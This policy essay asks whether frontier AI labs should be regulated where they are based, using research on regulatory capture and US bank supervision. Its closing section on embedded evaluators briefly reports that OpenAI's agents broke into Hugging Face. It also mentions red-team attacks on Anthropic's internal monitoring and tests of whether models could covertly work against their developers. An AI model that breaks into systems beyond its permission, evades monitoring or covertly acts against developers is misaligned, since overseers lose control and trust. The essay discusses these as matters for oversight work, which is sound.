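# Should Frontier AI Labs Be Regulated by the Places That Host Them?

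## What is a host regulator, and why might location matter?

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are the companies and institutes that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. There are few of them, and most are clustered in a few areas. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google and Meta run much of their AI work from campuses a short drive south. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, is headquartered in London. Moonshot AI and several other Chinese developers work in Beijing, while MiniMax and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory work in Shanghai. Exceptions include DeepSeek in Hangzhou and Mistral in Paris.

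A lab's host jurisdiction is the city, state or country where it has its main offices and staff. A host regulator is a public body that oversees labs and answers to the government of that place. For the San Francisco labs, the obvious candidates are California agencies such as Cal OES, the state's emergency office, which receives incident reports under SB 53, a 2025 law. London has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a national body that tests frontier models but issues no rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, is based in Beijing, as are several of the developers it oversees. The United States is also a host jurisdiction, so a federal agency in Washington counts as a host regulator even though its staff work some 2,400 miles from San Francisco.

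People disagree about whether these governments should regulate the labs. Supporters of local oversight expect a regulator near the labs to hire better staff and hear about problems sooner. Critics expect it to go easy on an industry that provides local jobs and tax revenue. The two sides often mean different things by "local" regulators.

### Three meanings of "local"

Closeness here means how physically near a regulator's staff are to the firm, whichever government they work for. Local answerability depends on who can replace the regulator's leaders, cut its budget or rewrite its mandate, and whether those people need votes in the place where the labs are. Revenue dependence exists if a regulator relies on fees from the firms it oversees, or if its government relies on taxes from those firms, their staff and their investors.

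| Body | Close to the Bay Area labs? | Answers to local politics? | Depends on the industry's money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field office of a US federal agency in San Francisco | Yes | No, its chiefs answer to the president and Congress | Little, unless the agency lives on industry fees |
| California state regulator, such as Cal OES | Partly: its headquarters is near Sacramento, about 90 miles away | Yes, to the governor and legislature | Indirectly, through the state's tax income |
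| European Commission's AI Office in Brussels | No | No, it answers to EU institutions | Hardly at all |

The field office deserves the most attention because its inspectors can walk to the labs but don't answer to a governor or state treasurer. Officials in Sacramento are in nearly the opposite position, since they have a long drive to the labs and work for politicians who spend the industry's tax revenue. If closeness helps regulators and tax dependence harms their work, a government could have regulators who are close to the labs without depending on their taxes.

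### What closeness could give a regulator

The most obvious benefit of being near the labs is hiring. People who know how to train and test large models already live there, and many would rather change employers than move. Regulators badly need them. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information about frontier AI, and they urge governments to build capacity quickly. They also assume that regulators can judge a company's safety practices better than they can write detailed rules for it. Judging those practices requires a good deal of contact with the company.

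Contact also gives officials soft information, meaning knowledge that is missing from a firm's formal reports. An official who often meets a lab's engineers may learn that the safety team has lost its best people, or that managers treat a test as a formality. A nearby official can also get to the lab on the same day as a serious incident.

The need for physical presence is less clear for AI labs than for chemical plants. An evaluator can query a model from anywhere, and a lab can send test results in seconds. The case for a nearby regulator therefore rests mostly on what regulators and lab staff tell each other in person and on who is willing to work for the regulator.

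### How a regulator comes to serve the industry

The case against host regulators rests on regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its most famous form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, rather than to protect the public. He said industries want four things from the state: subsidies, barriers against new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products, and help in fixing prices.

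Stigler tested the idea on truck weight limits in the 48 US states of the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks. States with short average rail hauls, where trucks hurt the railroads most, tended to set tighter limits. States with many farm trucks set looser ones. These two variables and road quality together accounted for about half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now treat it as the founding text on the subject.

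Correlations of this kind are weaker evidence than they look. Almost any rule makes someone richer, so a scholar who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. They define capture as the process or result of an industry deliberately and repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone alleging capture should therefore offer an account of the public interest that critics could refute, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry acted on purpose and caused an appreciable part of the move. An official's friendly relations with a nearby lab would not meet that standard.

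Carpenter and Moss also distinguish Stigler's kind of capture, in which incumbents obtain rules that keep rivals out, from what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. The second kind is the main worry with AI. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. Most feared that rules would be too weak or that there would be none. Only three discussed firms using AI policy against competitors.

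Companies can capture a regulator in several ways, and location affects some more than others. Lobbying is the most familiar. Advocacy, which includes private meetings and salon dinners, came up in 13 of the 17 interviews. Agenda-setting, such as telling policymakers that regulation would mean losing a race with China, came up in 15. Being nearby makes the dinners easier to arrange, but it matters less for other lobbying because lobbyists travel.

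The revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees, probably depends more on place. An official in San Francisco could join a lab without moving house, and that prospect could influence officials even without an explicit offer, since they can see where their predecessors went. Two of the experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became involved with Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. The experts disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in early 2024. Some expected it to grow once rules took effect, partly because few credible AI specialists have no ties to industry. But a regulator that bars such moves will find it harder to recruit the people it needs.

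Regulators can also be captured more subtly, by coming to share the industry's outlook while sincerely believing that they serve the public. The legal scholar James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's volume, calls this cultural capture. The idea dates back to at least 1892, when Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the federal railroad commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have long quoted his letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter is no evidence of what the commission did.

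*Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the geographical version of the argument to AI. It notes that AI expertise gathers in particular communities, where regulators mix with the staff of the firms they regulate. Interviewees raised a related effect, the prestige of technical experts and famous executives, in seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews. But no interviewee suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak believes happened in finance.

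Relying on the firm's own information is another route, and it has little to do with distance. In nine interviews, people mentioned companies managing what officials get to know, for instance by releasing less about OpenAI's GPT-4 than developers had released about earlier models. A regulator in San Francisco would have the same trouble getting information as one in Brussels, unless one of them had another source.

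Exit threats are the route most closely tied to hosting. A firm threatens to move, or to change regulators, if rules become stricter. Carpenter and Moss describe banks that choose their markets or legal form to come under the least rigorous supervisor. In AI, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites German authorities who discussed withdrawing laws to stay attractive to tech companies. Such a threat frightens a government that would lose jobs and taxes, but it has much less force against one whose rules apply to any firm that sells there, wherever its offices are.

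These routes are better documented than their results. Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006) surveyed models of revolving doors, informational lobbying and coercive pressure, and judged the evidence then available to be scarce. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that US AI policy was already captured. At the time, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were not enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts' testimony is about how companies influence the writing of laws. Two years later, Birhane and colleagues identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, but they say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Nobody has yet shown that the places that host labs regulate them more gently.

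A local government can also be lenient without being captured. Christopher Carrigan studied the Minerals Management Service, the US offshore drilling regulator that many observers called captured after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter report his finding that some of the pressure in the industry's favour came from voters and elected legislators, who had given the agency aims that could conflict. If Californians want their officials to go easy on the labs because the labs pay for schools, officials who do so are representing their voters. People elsewhere bear the same risks but receive none of the taxes and have no vote. Local politics can also work against the labs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, media companies, health care and education among the groups whose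 interests AI threatens, and some of them are powerful in the host jurisdictions too.

### Why distance is no cure

A distant regulator may still depend on the industry, because a regulator that knows little has to ask the industry for information and rely on the answers. Nolan McCarty, a political scientist, built a formal model of this problem in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In the model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate an industry. The firm holds nearly all the knowledge about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by watching how the firm regulates itself. As Moss and Carpenter summarise his argument, policy in such a field may favour the industry even when every official is honest.

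Limited evidence from real agencies points the same way. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three US public health agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, with the federal firearms bureau. The health agencies had developed their own scientific expertise and gained some independence from the industries they regulated. The firearms bureau was far less independent of gun dealers. The politics of drugs and guns in the United States differ in other ways too, so the comparison is weak evidence on its own, but it does count against the idea that a lack of expertise keeps a regulator honest.

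Adding more regulators does not clearly solve the problem either. Some economists argue that a firm finds it harder to collude with several agencies than with one. Moss and Carpenter answer that in a very complex field, splitting oversight may leave each agency with less capacity and a greater need for industry insiders.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter express the value of a regulation as B − K − C, where B is its benefits, K its costs, and C the loss from capture. Capture is strong when this value is below the minimum net benefit that would justify the rule, and weak otherwise. They suspect that strong capture is rare. A regulator that is somewhat too friendly to the labs can still be worth having, and can be worth more than a strict one that can't see what the labs are doing.

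### Detection times action

In a very simple model of that trade-off, the share of violations a regulator corrects equals the chance that it detects a violation times the chance that it acts on one it has detected.

In an invented example, a distant regulator detects 30% of violations and acts on 90% of those, so it corrects 0.30 × 0.90 = 27% of the total. A nearby regulator detects 60% but, being friendlier, acts on only 60% of those, so it corrects 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%. The nearby regulator corrects more as long as it acts on more than 45% of the violations it detects, because 0.60 × 0.45 is also 27%. In general, a regulator that detects twice as many violations can be half as likely to act on each one and still correct the same number.

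The three meanings of "local" affect the model in different ways. Closeness should improve detection, but it may weaken officials' will to act if they come to share the labs' outlook. Revenue dependence does not improve detection and mainly affects the will to act. Local answerability can strengthen or weaken that will, depending on what voters want.

The model assumes a fixed number of violations, but a firm that expects to be caught and punished will commit fewer. It counts all violations equally, so a regulator that corrects many trivial ones and ignores the dangerous one would score well. The two chances are also not independent. Engineers may talk more freely to an official they expect to be lenient, and an agency that doesn't want to act may stop looking.

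Even so, enforcement records can mislead. Suppose each invented regulator faces 100 violations. The distant one finds 30 and drops 3, while the near one finds 60 and drops 24. Anyone who judged them by the cases they dropped would call the near regulator captured, even though it corrected 36 violations and the distant one corrected 27.

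## Do banks take fewer risks when their supervisors are nearby?

The best evidence on whether nearby regulators do better comes from banking. The United States has thousands of banks, examiners visit each one regularly, and agencies have often changed which examiners go where. Economists can therefore compare banks whose supervisors moved away with neighbouring banks whose supervisors stayed. They can also compare what state and federal examiners conclude about the same bank.

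### Who supervises American banks

A US bank chooses its supervisors when it chooses its charter, the licence that lets it operate. A bank with a national charter is supervised by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency with headquarters in Washington and field offices around the country. A bank with a state charter is supervised by its state's banking department and by either the Federal Reserve, if it has joined the Federal Reserve System, or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. In October 2020 there were 1,060 national banks, 736 state banks under the Federal Reserve and 3,242 under the FDIC (Perkins 2020, *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators*).

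Examiners must carry out a full on-site examination of every bank at least every 12 months, or every 18 months for many smaller banks. They read loan files, question managers and give the bank a CAMELS rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), based on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A poor rating raises what the bank pays for deposit insurance and can stop it from merging or opening branches.

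### What happened when field offices closed

The OCC has more than 60 field offices, and it has opened some and closed others over the years. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2017) traces these changes between 1984 and 2014 using the agency's old internal telephone directories, which listed every office's address. It then examines what banks did after their field office closed and another took over.

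The OCC tended to close a small office when a larger office nearby was losing business, and then merged the two. This makes it less likely that the agency closed offices because the banks they supervised were already in trouble. The economists also compared each affected bank with other banks in the same metropolitan area in the same quarter, so that a local slump would hit both groups. State-chartered banks in the same places, which the OCC does not supervise, showed no effect.

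The banks that lost their field office let their capital slip. Their tier 1 capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors or the insurance fund have to, fell as a share of total assets by 3.7% more than at the comparison banks. A bank that would otherwise have held capital worth 8% of its assets therefore held about 7.7%. The gap opened about a year after the closure and lasted for more than four years. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* attributes the fall to payouts to shareholders rather than losses on bad loans. The banks raised dividends by 10% more than unaffected banks did. When the OCC opened an office nearby, banks did the opposite, by a similar amount.

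More of the affected banks also failed two to three years after the closure. This result is weaker than the one on capital, because in the strictest comparison it is significant only at the 10% level. The researchers detected no change in enforcement actions, even though the banks had become riskier.

In their summary, the economists report that office closures had larger effects where they lengthened the drive between the bank and its supervisor, but their regression tables give this weaker support. In the strictest comparison, extra driving time made no significant difference in the sample as a whole, and it made one in only a single size group of banks, which supplied about 4% of the observations. The economists also tested some other explanations. If the damage came from broken relationships, banks that had dealt longest with the closed office should have reacted most, but they reacted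 least. Differences in competence or staffing between offices don't seem to explain the effect either, because it remains when the economists compare banks under the same office. I think the effect of closures is well supported, and distance is the most likely reason for it.

It is odd that closing field offices affected banks' capital ratios, because banks report their capital every quarter and officials in Washington can read those reports without a field office. But a capital ratio does not show how risky a bank's loans are, so it does not show whether 8% is enough for that bank. Field examiners judge this, and they often require a bank to hold much more than the legal minimum. Gopalan and colleagues found that the effect of closures works through the CAMELS ratings, which record the examiners' judgement. The effect also stayed about the same across the whole period, so three decades of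 better computers and communications did not make the nearby office redundant.

Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage reached a similar result with different data in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*. They studied closures of FDIC, Federal Reserve and OCC offices between 2002 and 2013, comparing community banks in the same county that were supervised by different offices. Community banks are small local lenders whose examiners travel to them. After a closure, the affected banks increased their lending by 6–10% and moved into riskier loans, such as those on commercial property. Their overall risk, on a standard measure of how close a bank is to insolvency, rose by 19–32% of the sample average. Risk rose more when the new office was further away.

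More lending is not bad in itself, and the old supervisors might have been too strict. The financial crisis of 2008–09 tested whether they had been. Banks that had lost their nearby supervisory office before the crisis had more bad loans during it, wrote off more loans and failed more often.

Lim and colleagues also found that the banks' accounts got worse after closures. Banks have a lot of discretion over how much money to set aside for loans they expect to go bad, and they began setting aside less and doing so later. This made their profits look better and their books harder to read. Supervisors were therefore visiting from further away and relying on less informative reports between visits. The banks' returns also fell relative to the risks they took, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that small banks had lost useful advice.

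A regulator can also lose staff when its office moves to a distant city. Lim and colleagues cite work by Kandrac and Schlusche on a savings bank supervisor that moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas in 1983. Most of its examiners quit, and the savings banks it oversaw became riskier.

Both closure studies measure the net effect of having examiners nearby. Some examiners may well have gone easier on bankers they saw every month, but what they learned by being close more than made up for any lost strictness. In both studies, though, the nearby examiners worked for a national agency, whose chiefs did not need votes in the town where the bank was.

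### State and federal examiners at the same bank

State examiners work for a local government, and the Riegle Act of 1994 makes it possible to compare them with federal examiners. Banks choose their charters, so a difference in ratings between state-chartered and federally chartered banks could reflect the banks rather than their examiners. But the act led state and federal examiners to take turns at most state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months, on a schedule that doesn't depend on the bank's condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used the confidential ratings from these examinations between 1996 and 2010.

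Federal examiners were much tougher than state examiners. They made 62% of downgrades, and 69% of downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners made 55% of upgrades. On average, a bank's rating got worse after a federal visit and recovered a little after the next state visit. Switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened the rating by about a third of its usual variation at a given bank. The gap was widest for management, the part of the rating that depends most on the examiner's judgement.

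When federal examiners took over, banks reported more capital, more overdue loans and lower profits, though their lending grew just as fast. Some began adjusting their books in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived.

Agarwal and colleagues could not tell from the gap in ratings which side was right, so they looked at what happened to the banks. States with softer examiners had more bank failures, and their banks repaid less of the bailout money they received in the crisis. The FDIC also had to sell failed banks' assets there at steeper discounts. The pattern also holds for individual banks. When federal examiners had been harsher than state ones by an additional standard deviation, the bank was 40% more likely to end up with a rating of 4 or 5. The researchers admit that this does not prove leniency caused the trouble. They add that the ideal number of troubled banks is above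 zero, since a banking system that never takes a loss is probably lending too little.

State regulators objected strongly to an early draft. Their professional association, CSBS (2012), wrote to the researchers that a harsher rating is not necessarily more accurate, and that state examiners understand local conditions that federal staff may miss. It also argued that state and federal examiners share findings and often attend the same meetings, so nobody can attribute a rating to one side alone. Esther George, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, made a similar complaint, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. The point about local knowledge is fair, but the point about cooperation is less damaging, because examiners who agreed on their ratings in advance would narrow the gap between state and federal ratings.

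### Why the state examiners were softer

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations and found the most support for concern about the local economy. The gap between state and federal ratings was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and it also widened when house prices fell. State examiners were most lenient when jobs and credit were scarcest, which is also when banks are most likely to be in trouble.

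A lack of skill also contributed to the gap between state and federal ratings. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more examiners with over five years' experience, gave ratings closer to the federal ones. The number of examiners per bank made no difference, nor did the department's budget relative to the assets it supervised.

Agarwal and colleagues found no support for their third explanation, corruption, in which they included the revolving door. States with more corruption convictions did not have softer examiners, and states where more examiners later took jobs in finance had tougher ones. That last result doesn't settle the question, because the researchers also use the rate of such moves to measure how good the examiners were. A state with good examiners might lose many of them to banks and still be strict, even if the hope of a bank job softened a few. In their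 January 2012 draft, the researchers had named capture by the industry as a partial explanation, but they left it out of the published version.

Fees are harder to rule out as a reason for state examiners' leniency. State banking departments charge for supervision in proportion to the banks' size, while the Federal Reserve and the FDIC charge nothing for examinations. Relative to federal examiners, state examiners were about 30% more lenient towards banks one standard deviation larger. Larger banks pay higher fees, but they also employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily switch charters, and the data cannot separate these possible reasons.

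The table sets this evidence beside the evidence on office closures.

| Evidence | What differed | What stayed the same | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed field offices (Gopalan and colleagues; Lim and colleagues) | How far examiners were from the bank | The type of agency and whom it answered to | Banks took more risk once examiners were further away |
| Alternating examiners (Agarwal and colleagues) | Whether examiners worked for the state or the national government, along with their training and funding | The bank and the rules | State examiners gave softer ratings |

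The two findings are compatible because one concerns how close examiners are to the banks and the other concerns whom they answer to. Closeness helped when examiners answered to a national agency, while answering to a state government made them softer, especially in a downturn. Both findings favour federal field offices, which have local staff and national bosses.

### Does taking turns solve the problem?

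Alternating state and federal examiners limits how long a soft examiner has a bank to itself, but it was still more lenient than having the stricter examiner there every time. Agarwal and colleagues could test this because many banks had faced state and federal examiners together before the rotation began. They compared state banks before and after the switch with similar national banks and savings banks, whose supervision had not changed. Once the examiners began taking turns, the state banks got better ratings, held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans.

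This comparison assumes that the stricter view prevailed when both teams visited together, which is plausible, but the researchers did not observe it directly. It also doesn't compare alternation with state supervision alone, and a tough visit every other time is presumably better than none. For Europe's planned banking union, Agarwal and colleagues recommended tripwires that would let a more distant regulator step in early, especially in bad times and at the largest banks.

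### Washington Mutual and the fees it paid

Supervision can go wrong without any local politics, as the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) shows. The OTS was a federal agency within the US Treasury that supervised thrifts, which are savings banks that specialise in home loans, and it was funded by the fees they paid. The largest thrift was Washington Mutual (WaMu), a Seattle bank with about $300 billion in assets. Its fees made up 12–15% of the agency's budget between 2005 and 2008, according to *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2010 summary from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. WaMu failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in US history.

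*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, counted more than 500 serious deficiencies that OTS staff had identified at WaMu and its subprime lending arm between 2004 and 2008. Yet the agency did not discuss an enforcement action internally until 2008, and it rated the bank 2, meaning fundamentally sound, every year from 2003 to 2007. In the simple model of detection and action, OTS detected many violations and acted on almost none.

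In a 2007 email that the subcommittee published, the OTS director, John Reich, called WaMu "my largest constituent". At every other thrift the agency kept its own record of whether the firm had fixed the problems examiners found, but at WaMu it relied on the bank's tracking system. WaMu staff persuaded the agency to downgrade a formal "criticism" of their lending to a "recommendation". The agency also used WaMu's data to argue against stricter federal guidance on risky mortgages. This case comes closer than most to Carpenter and Moss's strict definition of capture, because the bank deliberately pushed for changes and policy changed.

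Even so, OTS did not learn everything through regular contact. In 2005 WaMu's own investigators found fraudulent information in 83% of the loans they reviewed from one California office and 58% of those from another. Nobody told the agency, which learned of it only after an insurer refused to cover one loan officer's business two years later.

Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, called the fee arrangement a "clear conflict of interest", according to InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*. The 2011 report mainly blamed a culture of deference, demoralised examiners and a focus on short-term profit, but said that conflicts of interest may also have played a part. Fees alone cannot be the explanation, because the OCC collects them too, and two of WaMu's former chief risk officers who had also worked under the OCC found it much stricter than the OTS. Reich told senators that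 a run by depositors, not his agency, had brought the bank down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*.

Lenders could choose their regulator, which gave OTS another reason to be lenient. It was funded by fees, so it gained revenue when a lender moved under its supervision and lost revenue when one left. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to OTS in 2007. Agarwal and colleagues, citing the official inquiry into the financial crisis, attribute the move to the OCC's closer scrutiny of property appraisals and the Federal Reserve's dislike of a risky type of loan.

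Having a second regulator did not help either. The FDIC had a strong reason to be strict, since WaMu held about $188 billion in deposits and the insurance fund held about $45 billion. But in 2006 OTS limited the number of FDIC staff on site, denied them data and refused to let them join an examination. The FDIC could have acted on its own but did not. A senior FDIC official told the subcommittee that OTS would have seen it as an "act of war".

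### What carries over to AI labs

The result on capital ratios weakens the argument that an AI regulator can work from anywhere because models and test results can be sent over the internet. Banks' figures reached Washington just as easily. Nearby examiners contributed a judgement about whether a good figure was good enough, and a regulator reading a lab's test scores faces the same question. Loan provisions are an even closer parallel, because a bank estimates its own future losses much as a lab assesses how dangerous its next model might be, and both have a reason to make the estimate look good.

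Training and experience brought state bank examiners closer to federal standards, but having more examiners did not. This favours overseeing AI labs with a small office of specialists rather than a large one of generalists.

Relying on fees from the firms it supervises would be a bigger problem for an AI regulator than it was for bank regulators. The Office of Thrift Supervision supervised hundreds of thrifts and still drew 12–15% of its budget from one of them. If five labs shared the cost of a regulator equally, each would supply 20%. Funding the regulator from general taxation would avoid this, though a host government may depend on the labs' taxes instead.

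Other parts of the evidence don't transfer to AI labs. The study of OCC offices uses about 280,000 quarterly observations of banks, and there are only a handful of frontier labs, so nobody could run the same test on them. The banks were also mostly small. The typical one in the alternation study had assets of around $100 million or a little more in 1996, while the largest banks have examiners who work inside them all year, which carries different risks. Researchers can also count bank failures within a few years, whereas a careless lab might go a long time without a visible accident.

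OTS examiners also had trouble taking stronger action before losses appeared. In a 2005 email, one wrote that it was "hard for us to justify doing much more than constantly nagging" while WaMu had suffered no real losses. The email is an exhibit in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), the record of the Senate hearing.

AI also has no equivalent of the CAMELS rating, which let economists see that state examiners were more lenient. Without a common scale, outsiders can't tell whether a lab has few problems or a lenient regulator. Governments could build a crude substitute by having two agencies grade the same lab's safety plan independently and publishing the difference.

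## What happens when supervisors work inside the firm?

Unlike the small banks in the studies of closed field offices, the largest American banks have resident examiners, who work on the premises all year. These examiners may see more of the bank's staff than of their own agency, whereas travelling examiners return to colleagues who have never met the banker. Resident examiners should therefore gain the most soft information and be at the greatest risk of capture.

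### What resident examiners do

In June 2012 Thomas Curry, then head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), told Congress that about 65 of his examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase. An examiner-in-charge leads a team like this, and its members specialise in areas such as lending, trading or compliance. They read the risk reports the bank writes for its own managers, question staff and test whether the bank's controls work. Federal law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. If they find a problem, they can require the bank to fix it, and the agency can fine the bank, remove its executives or order it to stop a practice.

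Close supervisory attention seems to make big banks safer. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, whose work Lim and colleagues summarise, studied the five largest banking groups in each Federal Reserve district, assuming that these get the most attention. These groups took less risk than groups of similar size that ranked lower in other districts. But the result covers supervisory attention in general, so some of the effect may come from work that examiners do in their own offices.

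Examiners who work inside a firm can still miss important problems. In 2012 JPMorgan's London traders lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded in 2013 that the bank had left the portfolio out of routine reports to the OCC, and it faulted the OCC for not investigating when the traders repeatedly broke the bank's own risk limits.

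### What New York Fed staff told David Beim

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, one of the Federal Reserve's 12 regional banks, supervises many of Wall Street's largest firms. After the 2008 crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim and a small team interviewed New York Fed staff, including people who supervised the banks. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) stayed internal until the official inquiry into the crisis released it.

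He found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, which made them slower to look for problems and less forceful in following up on them. Many believed they would learn more if they avoided confrontation. Inside the New York Fed, people sought consensus so hard that objections lost their force, and junior staff were afraid to contradict their bosses. One interviewee had seen capture set in among an on-site team within three weeks.

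Three weeks is very quick, and the remark is one person's impression after a disaster. Beim had no comparison group of supervisors who worked elsewhere. Much of what he described, such as the fear of speaking up, was a fault of the New York Fed's own management and would have affected examiners wherever they worked. The New York Fed also has another local tie: banks in its district elect six of its nine directors. Directors take no part in supervising particular banks, but this arrangement makes it harder to blame everything on where the examiners worked.

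### The Segarra recordings

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in late 2011 as an examiner working at Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed fired her about seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and in September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of them. Segarra said that her superiors had pressed her to drop her conclusion that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest.

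The most useful recordings concern a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander, which the senior New York Fed official at Goldman called "legal but shady". After the examiners questioned Goldman about it, one worried that if they pushed too hard, Goldman would stop telling them about such deals. The examiners acted as if Goldman were doing them a favour by sharing the information, even though they had a legal right to it.

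The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about its supervision and said it had dismissed Segarra for her performance. Goldman said it did have policies on conflicts of interest. A federal judge had already thrown out Segarra's lawsuit, ruling that the law protecting bank whistle-blowers did not cover her complaint, which left her account untested. Dudley told senators in November 2014 that a bank supervisor is more like a fire warden than a police officer. On that view, some of the politeness on the tapes is part of the job, because the supervisor is trying to get the bank to fix problems before they cause damage.

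A few minutes of broadcast excerpts from 46 hours of recordings can't show how often examiners backed down. Still, the tapes match what Beim's interviewees had described two years before Segarra arrived, and they don't depend on anyone's memory.

### Moving examiners out

The OCC asked outsiders to review its supervision of large and midsize banks. Jonathan Fiechter, a former regulator, led a team of supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, which reported in December 2013. Lim and colleagues quote the report's warning that some examiners stayed at one bank for many years, grew stale and became "too familiar with the mid-management". The reviewers urged the agency to reconsider stationing so many examiners inside the banks.

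The OCC kept its resident teams, but in 2014 it decided to move some examiners from bank premises to its own offices and to rotate staff between banks more systematically. It accepted that it would lose some soft information in return for independence. Economists have no good way to test whether this was worthwhile, because there are too few large banks to compare.

Since 2005, federal law has required senior examiners to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently oversaw.

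### Does the revolving door make examiners soft?

Two studies suggest that the usual story about the revolving door is too simple. For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, who also co-wrote the comparison of state and federal examiners, traced bank regulators' careers through a large sample of online CVs. They found that more regulators left for the industry when enforcement was intense. If regulators went easy on banks in exchange for jobs, more should have left when enforcement was light.

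They preferred an explanation they called regulatory schooling. Banks facing tough enforcement need people who understand the rules, so strict and complicated regulation raises the market value of a regulator's knowledge. This creates its own bad incentive, because regulators who plan to leave gain from rules that only regulators can follow. They also found that regulators, especially the better educated ones, were staying for shorter periods, and that departures rose in booms. This problem would probably be severe for an AI regulator competing with the labs for staff.

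*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) studies financial firms that hired former regulators. Share prices tended to rise when a firm made such a hire, which would fit either expertise or useful connections. But the firms' risk then fell, which fits expertise better. The hire may not have caused that fall, because a firm that had already decided to be more careful might also seek out a former regulator.

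Both studies report averages, so they can't rule out that some examiners softened findings with a future job in mind. But they suggest that the revolving door is a weaker objection to resident supervision than the daily dependence on a bank's goodwill that Beim and Segarra described.

### Evaluators move into the labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, citing bank supervisors as a precedent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge. On 15 October Anthropic started giving such access to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*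 (2026) likens the evaluators to resident bank examiners.

A few weeks earlier, Apollo Research, a British evaluator, had made the technical case for working inside labs. Outside testers used to get a finished model shortly before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a lab's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, and outsiders can't learn about those procedures just by querying the model.

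Inside access has already revealed things that the labs had missed or had put more gently in public. In March 2026, after one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, METR reported several new vulnerabilities, and it reported more at OpenAI in October. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. Only people who had seen the private version could have compared the two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but thought that Anthropic had plausibly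 crossed its own early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's version, which it announced on 16 November, is narrower. It signed agreements with four organisations, each of which has a set task:

- Apollo Research has six people inside for four months, checking whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
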